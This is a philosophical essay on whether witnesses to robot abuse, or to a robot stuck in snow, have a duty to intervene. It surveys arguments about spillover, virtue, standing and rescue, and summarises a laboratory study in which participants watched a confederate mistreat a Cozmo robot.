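Sweeney thinks there is little evidence that harming robots leads to harming people. People who abuse animals may be more likely than others to abuse humans, but this correlation does not show that one kind of abuse causes the other, since an aggressive person may do both. The inference is even harder to make for robots, because people believe that a dog yelps from pain but do not believe that a robot does.

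Flattery agrees that researchers have not established the direction of causation, but suggests that continued cruelty to animals could strengthen whatever trait underlies both kinds of abuse. He also doubts that beliefs matter as much as Sweeney supposes. He cites experiments by Christoph Bartneck and collaborators in which people were more reluctant to hit or switch off robots that simulated intelligence and emotion, although they almost certainly did not think the robots could feel.

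This shows that people can feel sympathy for something they believe to be a machine, but not that suppressing this sympathy weakens their sympathy in general. Surgeons have to overcome a reluctance to cut into living bodies, and we do not expect this to make them more violent at home. They know why they are cutting and whom it helps. Overcoming a reluctance to hurt a robot for fun may affect people differently, but Flattery would need to show that it does.

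Sweeney also explains why people feel for robots, using a theory she calls fictional dualism. On this view, a social robot is a mechanical object with a fictional character laid over it. The designers supply the movements, looks and sounds, and people imagine the rest. When a Roomba gets stuck under the sofa, its owner pities a character who wants to get out, although the vacuum cleaner itself wants nothing. Sweeney therefore thinks we should compare our feelings for robots with those we have for characters in films rather than for pets. A film audience may leave the cinema in tears and laugh about it minutes later.

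Fictional dualism explains the reactions in Darling's workshop well, since people often feel sorry for characters they know are invented. Whether such feelings affect our habits is a separate question, and Flattery notes that Sweeney's central claims are empirical. Making a character suffer also differs from watching it suffer, because someone who beats a robot has to keep deciding to hit it.

Video games are a closer comparison, because players do choose to hurt the characters. Sweeney recalls that journalists and politicians blamed shooting games for several school shootings in the United States at the end of the twentieth century. Many of the attackers had also felt alienated at school and been diagnosed with depression, but this got much less attention. She adds that adolescents who play computer games, including violent ones, tend to be closer to their families, think better of school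 and have good mental health. But this is also only a correlation, so by her own standard it does not show that the games benefit them.

Flattery cites a 2020 resolution in which the American Psychological Association linked violent games to more aggressive behaviour and less empathy, but notes that other studies find no such link. Neither he nor Sweeney thinks researchers have established that the games cause serious violence. Flattery argues that animals are a better comparison for robots than game characters, because robots have bodies and so seem more like beings that can feel.

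Sweeney next asks whether abusing robots could train people to abuse other people. She argues that shooting games do not teach players to shoot, because pressing buttons on a controller is very different from firing a gun. She concedes that this argument is less convincing for robots, since kicking a robot is physically quite like kicking a person, but says the two would still feel different. A student who had practised self-defence only on a robot would not be ready for soft flesh, sweat and blood. Even if engineers removed those differences, she thinks hurting someone who can feel pain would remain much harder emotionally.

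The point about sweat and blood is fairly weak, because boxers learn a good deal from punching bags. Sweeney is right that willingness to hurt people matters more than technique, since most adults already know how to kick, but she provides no evidence that abusing robots leaves this willingness unchanged. She also suggests that hitting robots might be a safe way to let off steam, which is as speculative as the view she criticises.

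### Direct evidence of spillover

Flattery says he knows of no study showing that treating robots badly causes people to treat humans badly. The closest thing to a direct test in Sweeney's paper is a 2021 study of children's speech by Hiniker and colleagues. Sweeney reports that children did not appear to carry conversational techniques they had learned and practised with artificial agents into their general conversations with humans. She suggests that children may keep their dealings with people and machines separate.

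If so, this is some evidence against Levy's fear that children will generalise from robots to people. But it has little bearing on desensitisation, because a child can practise a way of speaking without suppressing any sympathy. The children were also practising something themselves, whereas Levy worries about what they learn from watching their parents.

Better tests would be difficult to run. Flattery points out, in discussing video games, that no ethics board would approve an experiment to see whether participants went on to assault people. Researchers could still have some people mistreat a robot over several weeks and others treat it well, then compare how rude or helpful each group was to a stranger. Even that would tell us little about the effects over years.

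Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, describes a stalemate over whether enjoying fantasies of bad behaviour makes people behave badly. Many social psychologists and some feminists think it obviously does, while many scholars of games and culture think there is little or no evidence for it. He also notes that roboticists who want robots to educate people have to assume that what people learn from robots affects their later behaviour. This makes it harder for them to dismiss the worry that mistreating robots leads people to mistreat each other. They could still do so consistently, because a child could learn fractions from a robot without learning anything about how to treat people.

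Even a small effect could still concern the public, because it would add up if millions of people regularly mistreated lifelike robots.

### What cruelty to a robot expresses

Sparrow wants an account of cruelty to robots that does not depend on spillover. He describes a man who speaks politely to his white robot butler but swears at his black one and sometimes beats it viciously. Sparrow expects many people to find this racist and wrong. They need not predict that the man will attack anyone, because his behaviour already seems to show contempt for black people.

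Sparrow explains such cases through virtue ethics. Virtues and vices consist partly of characteristic thoughts, emotions and fantasies, so someone can show a vice without harming anybody. If only a cruel person would enjoy "torturing" a robot, a man who enjoys it is already cruel. This also gives a reason to criticise the man in case B if he beats his robot for pleasure in an empty park.

It is hard to know what a particular act expresses. In 2015 an employee of Boston Dynamics kicked its robot dog, Spot, to show how well it kept its balance. Many viewers called this cruel, but a person can demonstrate a robot's balance without taking pleasure in its apparent pain. Monash Lens suggests that occasional hostility toward robots in shared spaces may even be a sign of a healthy democracy when governments use robots to spy on and police people. People may also laugh at a falling robot for the same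 reason they laugh at slapstick. Sweeney mentions children who find it funny to make a video game skateboarder crash into walls. A witness to a single kick often cannot tell whether it shows cruelty, and would need to see more before condemning the kicker's character.

Sparrow does not think that kindness to robots reflects well on anyone. He imagines a man who pats his robot dog every day, takes it for walks, gives it "treats" and speaks to it kindly, and he finds nothing admirable in this. Yet he thinks beating the same robot would show real vice, and he offers two explanations for the difference.

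We generally judge failed attempts at good and evil differently. An incompetent attempt at murder is nearly as bad as a murder, because it shows much the same motive. But a hopeless attempt to help is much less admirable than actual help, and may make us doubt that the person cared. Cruelty can't hurt a robot and kindness can't benefit it, but this failure reduces the merit of the kindness more than the wrongness of the cruelty.

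The other explanation is that virtue requires practical wisdom, which includes understanding how the world works. Someone who acts out a fantasy of caring for a dog may lose sight of the difference between a dog and a representation of one. A cruel person can also ignore what his victim really is without being any less cruel. Sparrow allows a rare exception for someone who understandably mistakes a robot for a real animal or person. A woman who ran into traffic to rescue what looked like an injured dog would be brave even if it turned out to be a robot.

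Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, criticises Sparrow's asymmetry. He asks, among other things, how much illusion it takes to prevent virtue and whether it matters morally that the kindness has a real recipient. The amount of illusion matters because a woman might speak gently to a robot dog while knowing that it cannot enjoy this. Sparrow could not then accuse her of confusing a robot with a dog, but he could still say that her gentleness is not kindness, because it benefits no one. Someone who sees virtue mainly as a matter of disposition could reply that she is exercising the same gentleness she shows to people. Cappuccio and colleagues would probably agree, since they think people can exercise virtues with robots as well as vices.

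Coeckelbergh also raises the risk of anthropocentric bias and examines what the argument assumes about knowledge. This fits his wider view that people know robots only as they appear in social life. But Sparrow needs only the claim that we have good reason to think present robots feel nothing, and Coeckelbergh's general doubts about knowledge do not show that claim to be false.

Sparrow says that audiences at his talks seemed to share his intuitions fairly widely, but he had not tested this formally. Researchers who later measured how virtuous people judged cruel and kind behaviour towards robots to be did not confirm the asymmetry he describes between the two. Their results count against the idea that most people share his reaction, but they do not refute his argument, because he also claims that we ought to judge cruelty and kindness differently.

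The asymmetry implies that concern for character can give a bystander a strong reason not to torment a robot but little reason to comfort one. In case C, a passer-by who frees a delivery robot from the snow may still deserve credit, but for helping the customer waiting for lunch, not the robot.

Friedman (2025), in *Artefacts of Change*, mentions the exchange between Sparrow and Coeckelbergh only in passing, but adds a worry about people who get on very well with their robots. A humanoid companion that satisfied its owner's every need would give the owner little practice in being patient with other people's faults. Friedman calls this loss of moral abilities "moral deskilling", a term from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, and presents it as a possibility, not an observed effect. If it did happen, treating robots gently would not be enough to prevent them from harming relations between people.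 It is unlikely to affect someone who passes a robot in the street, but it might affect a society that relied heavily on robot companions.

### Harm to users and to oneself

Coeckelbergh has also argued that a robot can have what he calls indirect moral standing because of how people relate to it. He gives four conditions, any one of which he thinks is sufficient:

1. Other people would regard someone who mistreated the robot as a bad person or as likely to mistreat humans.
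2. A user has become attached to the robot.
3. People play or work with the robot, and it is good for this to continue.
4. A user seriously doubts whether the robot has moral status.

The attachment condition applies most clearly to strangers. Coeckelbergh gives the example of a care robot that comforts a patient. Other people should not hit it, because the patient's feelings matter even if the robot has none. The shared-activity condition works similarly, and he compares it with a blind person's need for a guide dog. Under both conditions, strangers owe their duties concerning the robot to the people who use it.

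The condition about reputation is less convincing, because people can think badly of someone for poor reasons. Neighbours may disapprove of a man for mowing his lawn on a Sunday, but this does not give the lawn moral standing. Their disapproval of robot abuse matters if the abuse really shows bad character, and we would need an argument like Sparrow's to establish that.

Coeckelbergh classifies the argument from doubt as indirect because it begins with a person's uncertainty. He thinks one user's doubt is enough to give the robot some standing, although others may question it, and that widespread agreement would justify giving it more. But someone who avoids hurting a robot because it might feel pain is afraid of wronging the robot. So the argument seems better suited to showing how people should act when they may have a direct duty to a robot.

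Friedman (2020) argues in *Human-Robot Moral Relations* that people can be the moral patients of their own actions toward robots, meaning that those actions can wrong the people who do them. She thinks that because people perceive robots as conscious, mistreating one may morally harm the person who does it. The robot itself is only a perceived moral patient. On this view, the man in case B would wrong himself by beating his robot, even in an empty park.

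Like Kant's claim about sympathy, this makes sense only if people can have duties to themselves. Some philosophers doubt that they can, because we can usually release others from what they owe us, and a duty would hardly bind a person who could release himself from it whenever he liked. Friedman's argument also gives a witness only limited grounds to act. Sweeney quotes John Stuart Mill's principle that society may use power over a person against his will only to prevent harm to others. Under that principle, the witness may tell the man that he is making himself callous, but she may not force him to stop for his own good.

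### Harm to onlookers and shared norms

Studies have found that watching a robot being beaten can upset people. Sweeney thinks this is a poor reason to ban such treatment. Millions of people, including children, watch boxers injure each other on television, and people admire rugby players for tackles that can cause serious harm. Many people also find tattoos distasteful, but a liberal society does not forbid them. She adds that distress at seeing a robot damaged fades quickly, as it does after a film, because people know the pain is not real.

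Sweeney herself notes, however, that players of violent games and sports take part freely, and that the violence stays within a restricted setting. Neither is true for the onlookers in case B. The children came to the park to play and did not choose to watch a man beat something that cries out. A film's title and screen also mark it as fiction, but a small child who comes across the beating may not know what she is looking at. These differences make the man's behaviour harder to defend as harmless entertainment, though they do not show that the law should forbid it.

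Sweeney also accepts that society can discourage behaviour without outlawing it. She writes that teaching a child to destroy all her teddies in sacrificial ceremonies is legal but not good parenting. Parents, teachers and strangers can therefore accept her objections to robot rights and still disapprove of robot abuse.

Most of the arguments from harm and character apply first to the abuser, who might become callous, reveal a vice or harm himself. A witness who walks past does not acquire the abuser's habits by doing so, and the abuser's duty to stop does not imply that the witness has a duty to make him stop. Harm to onlookers and to shared norms involves third parties more clearly, because it affects people who had no part in the abuse.

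If Levy is right about the example adults set, what adult bystanders do also matters. Children who see a man beat a robot while everyone else carries on as usual may conclude that nobody minds. A witness who calmly tells him to stop gives them a reason to think otherwise. This inference from Levy's view gives her a reason to speak up for the children's sake, but only if they are there. If she and the man were alone in the park, she could set an example only for him.

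## When not harming becomes a duty to help or step in

Most writers who object to robot abuse argue that the abuser should stop, for the robot's sake or for other people's. Few add that anyone else must stop him. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor interviewed for Northeastern University's *Should robots have rights?*, likes the idea of giving robots negative rights, which "permit or oblige inaction". If a delivery robot had a negative right not to be kicked, a pedestrian who walked past while someone else kicked it would still have respected that right.

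One person's wrongdoing does not automatically give other people a duty to prevent it, so we need a further argument to show that a bystander should have done something. A man who fails to turn up for dinner with a friend treats her badly, but the diners at the next table have no duty to phone him.

### Pogge and Whitby

A visitor to AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer questions from the public, asked about lifelike dolls, video game characters and humanoid robots, including whether people have a duty to help a game character in need and whether they should refrain from punching dolls for fun. Thomas Pogge (2011) replied that he saw no moral reasons to help or protect such entities, because they have no interests that anyone could set back. But he thought there were moral reasons not to "hurt" them, since each of us presumably has better things to do to improve ourselves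 or the world.

This is a weak reason not to punch a doll, since it counts about as much against spending an afternoon watching bad television. It also counts against defending the doll, because a witness presumably has better things to do too. But Pogge was asked only about the entities themselves. The company in case A and the children in case B do have interests, so someone could accept everything he says and still think a witness should step in for their sake.

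Three years earlier, in *Sometimes it's hard to be a robot*, Whitby called for informed debate about the abuse of robots and for urgent changes to professional codes. He asked how much sexual or violent "abuse" of an artificial agent we should allow before we censure the abuser. Censure comes from third parties, so this is closer to a positive duty than anything in Pogge's answer. But Whitby put the question to designers, and a professional code does not bind bystanders.

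*Response to Sometimes it's hard to be a robot* (2008) identifies four actors in Whitby's article: the person who behaves badly, the robot, human third parties and the designer. The moral question there is largely whether the bad behaviour harms the third parties and, if so, whether to prevent it. This framing presents bystanders as people who may need protection but leaves open whether they should protect anyone themselves.

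Harold Thimbleby (2008), also responding to Whitby, called any ethics for or of robots a "seductive mix of fiction and reality" and wanted a more rigorous framework for discussing it. Philosophers have a fairly rigorous framework for deciding when people must help one another, but they developed it for humans.

### When people must help a stranger

Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. He ought to wade in and pull the child out, because muddy clothes are insignificant compared with a death. He states the underlying principle in two forms:

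1. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
2. If we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it.

Singer was writing about refugees starving in East Bengal, but the difference between the two forms also matters in case C, where a delivery robot is stuck in snow. The first form might require a passer-by with nothing urgent to do to push the robot free, because losing ten seconds matters less than spoiling a customer's meal. The second form would not require this, because a cold lunch is bad but not very bad. Under either form, any duty to push would be owed to the customer and not to the robot, unless being stuck is bad for the robot.

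Other philosophers set narrower conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* describes an influential proposal on which a person must help someone else when all of the following hold:

- The other person risks significant loss of, or damage to, a basic interest.
- The helper's action is necessary to prevent it.
- The action is likely to succeed.
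- It involves no significant risk, cost or burden to the helper, and the expected benefit outweighs whatever burden there is.

If someone better placed is about to act, the passer-by's help is not necessary, so she has no duty to give it.

A witness to robot abuse can often step in successfully and with little burden to themselves. But a duty to help also requires that there be harm to prevent, and that condition is much harder to meet. A child who sees a toy beetle on its back has no duty to turn it over, however easy that would be, because no one is harmed if it stays there.

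Moral status might not be enough to create a duty to help either. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) argues that a machine that counts as an agent deserves some of the protection we give human agents, so its owner should not lie to it merely because lying is convenient. But the paper also expresses doubt that machines are similar enough to sentient beings for us to have a utilitarian obligation to promote their welfare. If this is right, people could wrong a robot by deceiving it, even though rescuing it would do it no good.

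Some philosophers deny that there is any general duty to help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bernard Gert holds that moral rules forbid causing harm, while helping is an admirable ideal except for people whose roles require it. On his view, a stranger would have no duty to rescue a robot even if it were in agony, though a technician employed to look after it might. A similar position limits the duty to people we have a special relationship with. Murphy (2020), in *Help and beneficence*, points out that this position has trouble accounting for emergencies in which someone could save a stranger's life with little sacrifice.

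In *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, David Miller thinks people have a duty to rescue strangers, but that it normally arises when rescuer and victim are physically close. The victim is then uniquely vulnerable to the rescuer's decision, and the two may exchange words or looks. He thinks it would be appalling to turn away after such an encounter because helping was inconvenient.

Miller, writing about human beings, argues that somebody should help because the victim faces severe harm and preventing it would be a small burden, and that the duty falls on this person rather than someone in another city because this person is close by. It would misuse his argument to say, as a relationist might, that a robot which turns its head and asks for help creates the same kind of encounter. The robot's gaze might single out one pedestrian from the crowd, but it cannot create a harm for her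 to prevent.

### Whose business it is

Even if the witness in case B has a good reason to want the man to stop beating his robot, he may tell her to mind her own business. Philosophers discuss this reply in terms of standing, a person's entitlement to blame or sanction someone else for a wrong. Linda Radzik, in *On Minding Your Own Business* (2011), criticises Stephen Darwall's theory of accountability for implying that everyone may sanction every wrongdoer for every misdeed. She defends principles for determining who has standing.

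*Why does possessing standing to blame matter* discusses a widely recognised "business condition", which says that blame is inappropriate from someone who has no stake in the wrong. A father whose daughter is crying at the edge of the playground has a stake in the man's beating of the robot, while a jogger on the far side of the park may not. The paper also argues that challenges to standing are useful because they improve our understanding of the supposed wrong. For example, the beating is the man's own business if it affects only his property, but if the robot can feel pain, his reply is no better than it would be from a man beating his dog.

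Owners are not always entitled to treat their property as they like. Mamak (2021), in *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human*, notes that a farmer may legally kill the animals he breeds and still face punishment for cruelty to them. A right to destroy something therefore does not imply a right to torment it. But an obvious reason for limiting what the farmer may do is that animals can suffer, so we cannot simply extend the same limit to robots.

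Some interventions also require more standing than others. Anyone may ask the man whether he is all right, or lead the children somewhere else. Calling him cruel requires more standing because it blames him, and so does pulling the robot out of his hands, because that interferes with his property. Miller argues that a bystander who cannot swim may threaten to throw a strong swimmer's expensive camera into the sea to make him rescue a drowning bather. In that example, saving a human life takes priority over property. Only the robot is in physical danger in case B, so the witness would need a much better reason than the one she has to justify using force.

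The stranger in case A cannot defend himself by saying that he owns the robot. But he might be an engineer testing its balance, so it is better for the witness to first ask what he is doing, unless he is obviously vandalising it.

### Silence and complicity

People sometimes say that a witness who keeps quiet takes part in the wrong. Radzik argues that minding one's own business is a virtue, though she acknowledges the view that a morally conscientious person does not look away from wrongdoing and that any moral matter is everyone's business.

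Complicity is a more serious charge than failing to help, because an accomplice shares responsibility for the wrong itself. Silence is complicity mainly when it contributes to the wrong. Suppose a teenager kicks a delivery robot to amuse three friends. Two of them laugh and film it, which gives him the attention he wants. The third says nothing, but the teenager may reasonably take this as approval, and the friend could easily say that it isn't funny. A woman waiting for a bus across the road has done nothing to encourage the kick. She may have a reason to call out, but she is not an accomplice if she stays silent.

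Staying silent about abuse of a machine can mean more among people who meet every day. In BBC Science Focus' *Robots are already with us*, Kate Darling recalls a man who noticed that someone at his company was repeatedly and unusually abusive to a chatbot that helped new employees. He asked her whether this was an issue for human resources, and she writes that we don't know. The chatbot had no body, but the same question could arise about a hospital's delivery robot. A colleague has more chance than a stranger to learn whether the abuse is a joke, a sign of stress or part of how the person treats people too, and can also raise it privately.

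Whether anyone should step in depends partly on who the victim is supposed to be. In *Robot Rights?* (2020), Birhane and van Dijk, who reject robot rights, compare a mistreated robot to the actor in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. Participants thought they were seriously hurting someone who was only acting, and some were traumatised even after learning this. Birhane and van Dijk argue that treating a robot as a slave likewise does it no injustice, and that the only possible victims are the person who has become a slave owner and perhaps society at large.

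A bystander who knew how Milgram's experiment worked would have had no reason to rescue the actor, but she might well have wanted to stop the experiment for the participant's sake. If the comparison holds, a witness to robot abuse is in a similar position, and any duty she has to step in is owed to the abuser or to the public. Her own silence adds very little to a harmful social practice, but the practice may become normal if everyone stays silent.

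### Several witnesses

A dozen people may see someone abuse a robot in a busy street, and any of them could report it. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are more likely to help when they are alone than when others are present, which psychologists call the bystander effect. *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping* re-examines the story that led to its discovery, in which 38 people supposedly watched a murder in New York in 1964 without intervening. The effect describes how people behave, not whether each witness has less of a duty to help when others are present.

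Singer thinks the presence of other bystanders does not lessen a person's duty to help. He finds it absurd to suppose that he would be less obliged to save a drowning child because other people were standing around doing nothing. He accepts that help already given, or reliably expected, changes what remains for others to do. By the same reasoning, a pedestrian who hears someone phoning the delivery company need not phone too, but she cannot excuse herself merely because somebody else could have phoned.

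Miller disagrees. He thinks that when several people could carry out a rescue, the duty first belongs to the group, which must divide it fairly. If the others refuse to cooperate, a willing person has a strong moral reason to act and may have a humanitarian duty to do so, but justice does not require her to do more than her share. He compares this with two men who borrow a car and damage it. If one won't pay his half of the repair bill, the other may have a reason to cover it but is not obliged to.

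The disagreement matters less for a toppled delivery robot than for a drowning child, because the child will die if nobody steps in, while the robot's delivery will probably just be late. Witnesses can quickly agree to split the work, with one phoning the company while another keeps the robot out of the way of bicycles.

Miller also says that where people are likely to need rescuing often, society should assign the task to paid professionals such as lifeguards. This fits case C well, because a company that sends robots out every winter can predict that some will get stuck and can pay staff to collect them. Relying on the people who happen to live beside a steep kerb would be unfair, since they would be freeing a robot several times a week for a business that had decided not to hire anyone to do it.

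### Acting on a small probability

A witness may be unsure whether the robot can be harmed at all. A common approach to decisions like this is to multiply the size of a possible harm by the probability that it is real. On this approach, she should intervene for the robot's sake if:

(probability that the robot is a moral patient) × (harm averted) × (chance of success) > cost

Here the harm averted is what the robot would be spared if it is a moral patient and the intervention works.

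These numbers are invented, only to show how the formula works. One unit of harm is as bad as a minute of mild discomfort for a person. Suppose a beating would do 200 units of harm to a robot that could suffer, objecting has an even chance of ending the beating, and the awkwardness and risk of objecting come to 5 units.

- If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the robot is a moral patient, the expected benefit is 0.001 × 200 × 0.5 = 0.1 units. This is less than 5, so the witness need not object for the robot's sake.
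- If the chance is 1 in 10, the expected benefit is 0.1 × 200 × 0.5 = 10 units. This is more than 5, so she should object.

With the other figures fixed, the result changes at a probability of 1 in 20. The abuser's decision is easier because he is sure to succeed if he chooses to stop. At a probability of 1 in 10, stopping spares the robot an expected 20 units, and he loses only a little amusement. Under uncertainty, a duty to refrain is therefore easier to justify than a duty to intervene.

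The formula also leaves out harm to people. If the children in case B would suffer 20 units of distress, a 50% chance of preventing it is worth 10 units, which gives the witness enough reason to object even if the robot feels nothing.

Such calculations can look more precise than they are. Nobody has measured the probability that a given robot is a moral patient. One informed person might put it at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in a million, and that difference alone would determine the result. Extreme guesses can also dominate the formula. If someone claims that a robot might suffer a trillion units of harm, even a one-in-a-billion chance that the claim is right gives an expected harm of 1,000 units, and people would have to set aside almost everything else to protect the robot. They could agree to ignore very small probabilities, but any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary.

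It is also easy to underestimate the downsides of stepping in, which should include the abuser's interest in being left alone and the possibility that objecting makes him hit harder. Even when the expected benefit slightly outweighs these downsides, the witness may have a good reason to act but no duty to. Most people think they may decline to do many things that would be worth doing on balance.

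A deeper objection is that duties of rescue do not come from adding up harms. Miller imagines a man hurrying to catch a weekly plane so that he can direct a famine relief operation that will stall without him. If he must still stop to save a drowning child, his duty cannot simply be to minimise harm. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, could answer that he should catch the plane, or that saving the person in front of you is a good practical rule because the results are more certain. Miller finds both answers unsatisfactory because he thinks the child has a right to be rescued.

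If the duty to rescue depends on a right to be rescued, it is unclear what duty, if any, follows from a 1 in 10 chance that a robot has moral status. Firefighters search a burning house even when it may be empty, so a duty to rescue can apply despite some uncertainty. But they know that anyone inside would have a right to their help. A witness to robot abuse can see the robot but doubts whether it is the kind of thing that could have such a right.

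### The three cases compared

The table applies the main grounds of duty to the three cases.

| Ground of duty | A: a stranger kicks a company's delivery robot | B: a man beats his own companion robot in front of children | C: a delivery robot is stuck in snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's own interests | A duty to refrain, and perhaps to intervene, if the kick feels bad to the robot; little evidence that it does | The same; the robot's cries are weak evidence, since designers may have added them | No duty unless being stuck feels bad to the robot |
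| Relationships and local custom | Bind people who know the robot, and others only where custom protects it | Bind the owner more clearly than strangers | Require help only where custom treats it as a duty |
| Property | The stranger must refrain; the witness has a modest reason to report him | Counts against interfering | Gives no duty to help; may make people hesitate to touch the robot |
| People who rely on the robot | A weak reason to set it upright or report the kick | None, unless someone besides the owner relies on it | A weak reason to free it if this is easy |
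| Onlookers | A reason to object if the kick frightens someone | The clearest reason to object | None, unless the robot blocks someone's way |
| Character and spillover | A reason for the stranger to stop, but a weak one for the witness to act | A reason for the owner to stop, and for the witness to object if the children might copy him | None |

The duty not to abuse a robot is the easiest to justify, because it requires almost no sacrifice and several of the reasons for it hold even if the robot feels nothing.

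Setting a robot upright or freeing it is usually kind but optional. It becomes more pressing if the robot is blocking the pavement and a wheelchair user would have to go into the road. A passer-by then owes it to the wheelchair user to move the robot or help in some other way.

Objecting makes most sense in case B, where the children are present, a calm remark may be enough, and there may be nobody the witness could usefully report the man to. In case A, the witness may reasonably prefer to report the kick. Reporting avoids confrontation and passes the problem to the company, which knows what the robot is worth and can check it for damage.

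The public has the task of supporting norms or rules, though nobody has to join every campaign. *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) gives an argument for protecting robots in public spaces whether or not they qualify as persons. It borrows the legal idea of an agent, who acts on someone else's behalf. On this approach, a person who obstructs a delivery robot interferes with an errand it is running for someone else. The public could support a rule against this without settling whether robots can suffer.

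In BBC Science Focus, Darling suggests more cautiously that it seems reasonable to keep children away from robot abuse until researchers know more about its effects. Parents and teachers can do this without a new law.

### Danger, human lives and attention

There is no duty to aid when helping would put the helper in significant danger, even if the victim is human, so no witness has to risk being attacked to protect a machine. A witness can move away before phoning the company, and need not lift a heavy delivery robot alone or follow it into traffic.

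When a robot and a person both need help, the person almost always comes first. Mamak considers which to save under several theories of moral status. Kant's indirect account clearly favours the human being, because only human beings are owed anything directly. A relational account probably does too, though Mamak finds it the least clear. An account based on a being's properties favours human beings over a robot with the intelligence of an insect, but it would treat a robot with capacities equal to ours as our equal. It might even favour a robot that surpassed us, a position Mamak attributes to Sparrow. Some environmental theories that do not put human beings at the centre also leave the answer open.

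Mamak thinks the law is much clearer than the philosophy. His example is the Polish offence of failing to aid someone in immediate danger of death or grievous injury. If a person is on fire and a witness has an expensive coat that could smother the flames, the witness must use the coat even though this will ruin it. Mamak argues that people must likewise sacrifice a robot to save a human being. Danger to the robot cannot excuse inaction, as danger to the witness or another human being can.

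Mamak is worried because, in a study he cites, people who attributed feelings to robots were less willing to sacrifice one to save a group of humans. Someone might also mistake a humanoid robot for a person and rescue it while a real person died. The rescuer would have committed no crime, but the law would have failed to protect the victim. Mamak therefore recommends that people be able to recognise humanoid robots at a glance, perhaps by a light on the head, and that robots identify themselves to self-driving cars.

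Emergencies of this kind are rare, and robots are more likely to compete with people and animals for attention. Birhane and van Dijk raise this concern in the subtitle of their paper, *Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead*. They have a point about campaigns and legislation, which take time that people could spend on exploited workers or neglected animals. Their argument is less convincing when applied to a witness who says "leave it alone" as she walks past, because she could hardly have used those two seconds to help anyone else.

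Another worry is that robot rights could erode human rights. Fasel, in *Robot Rights without Human Frights*, thinks this worry is justified but can be reduced. He thinks the main threat comes from arguments that base a robot's entitlements on its individual characteristics, because they invite people to compare robots with human beings. A local rule against vandalising delivery robots avoids that comparison if its purpose is to protect the robots' owners and users.

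## Experiments in which people watched a robot being abused

Roboticists have staged robot abuse in laboratories to see whether witnesses step in. A confederate, who poses as a participant, mistreats a robot according to a script while the real participant sits close enough to stop him. The real participants are not quite bystanders, because they have agreed to do a task with the robot and may already have played a game with it. They might therefore care about it more than a pedestrian cares about a delivery robot. Like bystanders, though, they don't own the robot and haven't been asked to protect it.

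### Insulting and knocking over a toy robot

In *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms* (2018), Tan, Vázquez and colleagues told participants that the study was a test of a robot and a game for learning Braille. Each participant sat in a small conference room with a 24-year-old male confederate and Cozmo, a small toy robot that drives around, makes wordless sounds and displays emotions. All three first played a tapping game, which the confederate lost on purpose so that his later bad temper would be believable. He and the participant then took turns matching Braille symbols to letters on a tablet. The experimenter left the room because participants might have behaved differently in front of someone in charge.

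The confederate got certain answers wrong and took his mistakes out on Cozmo. In the first round he only insulted it, with remarks such as "stupid toy". In the second he also lifted it, pushed its head down, shook it and knocked it over.

Tan and colleagues varied two aspects of the robot's behaviour. For half the participants, Cozmo was "empathetic": it acted happy when someone answered correctly and sad when someone made a mistake. For the other half it did not react to answers. Cozmo also responded to the abuse in one of three ways:

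- It ignored the abuse.
- It displayed sadness, then lowered its head and shut down for 15 seconds.
- It displayed sadness in the first round and anger in the second.

The experiment had six versions, with eight participants in each. Another eight sessions did not count because the robot malfunctioned or the confederate strayed too far from his script.

Of the 48 participants, 45 set Cozmo upright after the confederate knocked it over. Thirty-eight did so in front of him, after 7.15 seconds on average, and the other seven waited until he had left to fetch the experimenter. During the task, 16 people moved the robot and 27 said something to discourage the abuse, but nobody plainly told the confederate to stop or said that he was doing something wrong. One person came close with "You probably shouldn't do that", and another asked whether the robot really bothered him that much.

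Tan and colleagues point out that people who intervene in conflicts between humans are often indirect too, perhaps to spare everyone embarrassment. A bystander also needs very little standing to set a robot upright, since doing so does not accuse the abuser of anything or restrict what he does next.

Participants disagreed about what counts as intervening. Twenty-seven said they had intervened, but the video coders had not seen ten of them speak up against the abuse, or move or touch the robot in response. Of the 21 who said they had not intervened, 19 had set the robot upright. The intervention rate was therefore 94% if righting the robot counts, 56% by the participants' own accounts, and zero if only an explicit demand to stop counts.

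### Empathy, shutdown and anger

The robot's empathy had mixed effects. Of the 24 people who worked with the empathetic robot, 17 said they had intervened, compared with 10 of the 24 who worked with the indifferent one. Yet only 4 people moved the empathetic robot, while 12 moved the indifferent one. Tan and colleagues suggest that participants felt freer to move a robot that seemed to have no role in the task. They also suggest that people were more likely to count setting the robot upright as intervening when it had to be upright to do its job. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers compared the groups on many measures, and a couple of differences this large could easily arise by chance. Empathy made no significant difference to how badly people thought the confederate had treated the robot.

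On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the verbal mistreatment at 6.63 when Cozmo shut down, 5.13 when it displayed sadness and anger, and 5.06 when it ignored the abuse. They also reported more distress when it shut down than when it displayed sadness and anger. But Cozmo's response did not significantly affect how many people intervened.

Tan and colleagues had expected the most people to defend the robot when it displayed emotion. They think the angry robot may have looked able to take care of itself. Some participants also found its noises annoying. Nearly everyone set the robot upright in every version, which left little room for a difference to appear. The researchers calculated that they would have needed about 1,200 participants to detect one.

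### Pity, tidiness and "not my place"

Afterwards, Tan and colleagues asked participants why they had or had not acted. The table shows the reasons people gave for setting the robot upright or otherwise intervening. It counts responses rather than people because the researchers combined the answers to two questions, and an answer could contain several reasons.

| Reason for acting | Responses |
|---|---|
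| Felt bad for the robot | 18 |
| Wanted the robot to work | 14 |
| The treatment did not seem right | 11 |
| Thought the experiment needed it | 10 |
| Did not want the robot to break | 9 |
| Wanted things to be orderly | 6 |
| Found the robot annoying | 5 |
| Other | 11 |

Pity was the most common reason people gave, but many of the others had nothing to do with the robot's welfare. Some people wanted a tidy table or a working machine. Others feared being blamed for damage, including one who wrote, "I don't have robot repair money". Someone might pick up a fallen lamp in a colleague's office for the same practical reasons.

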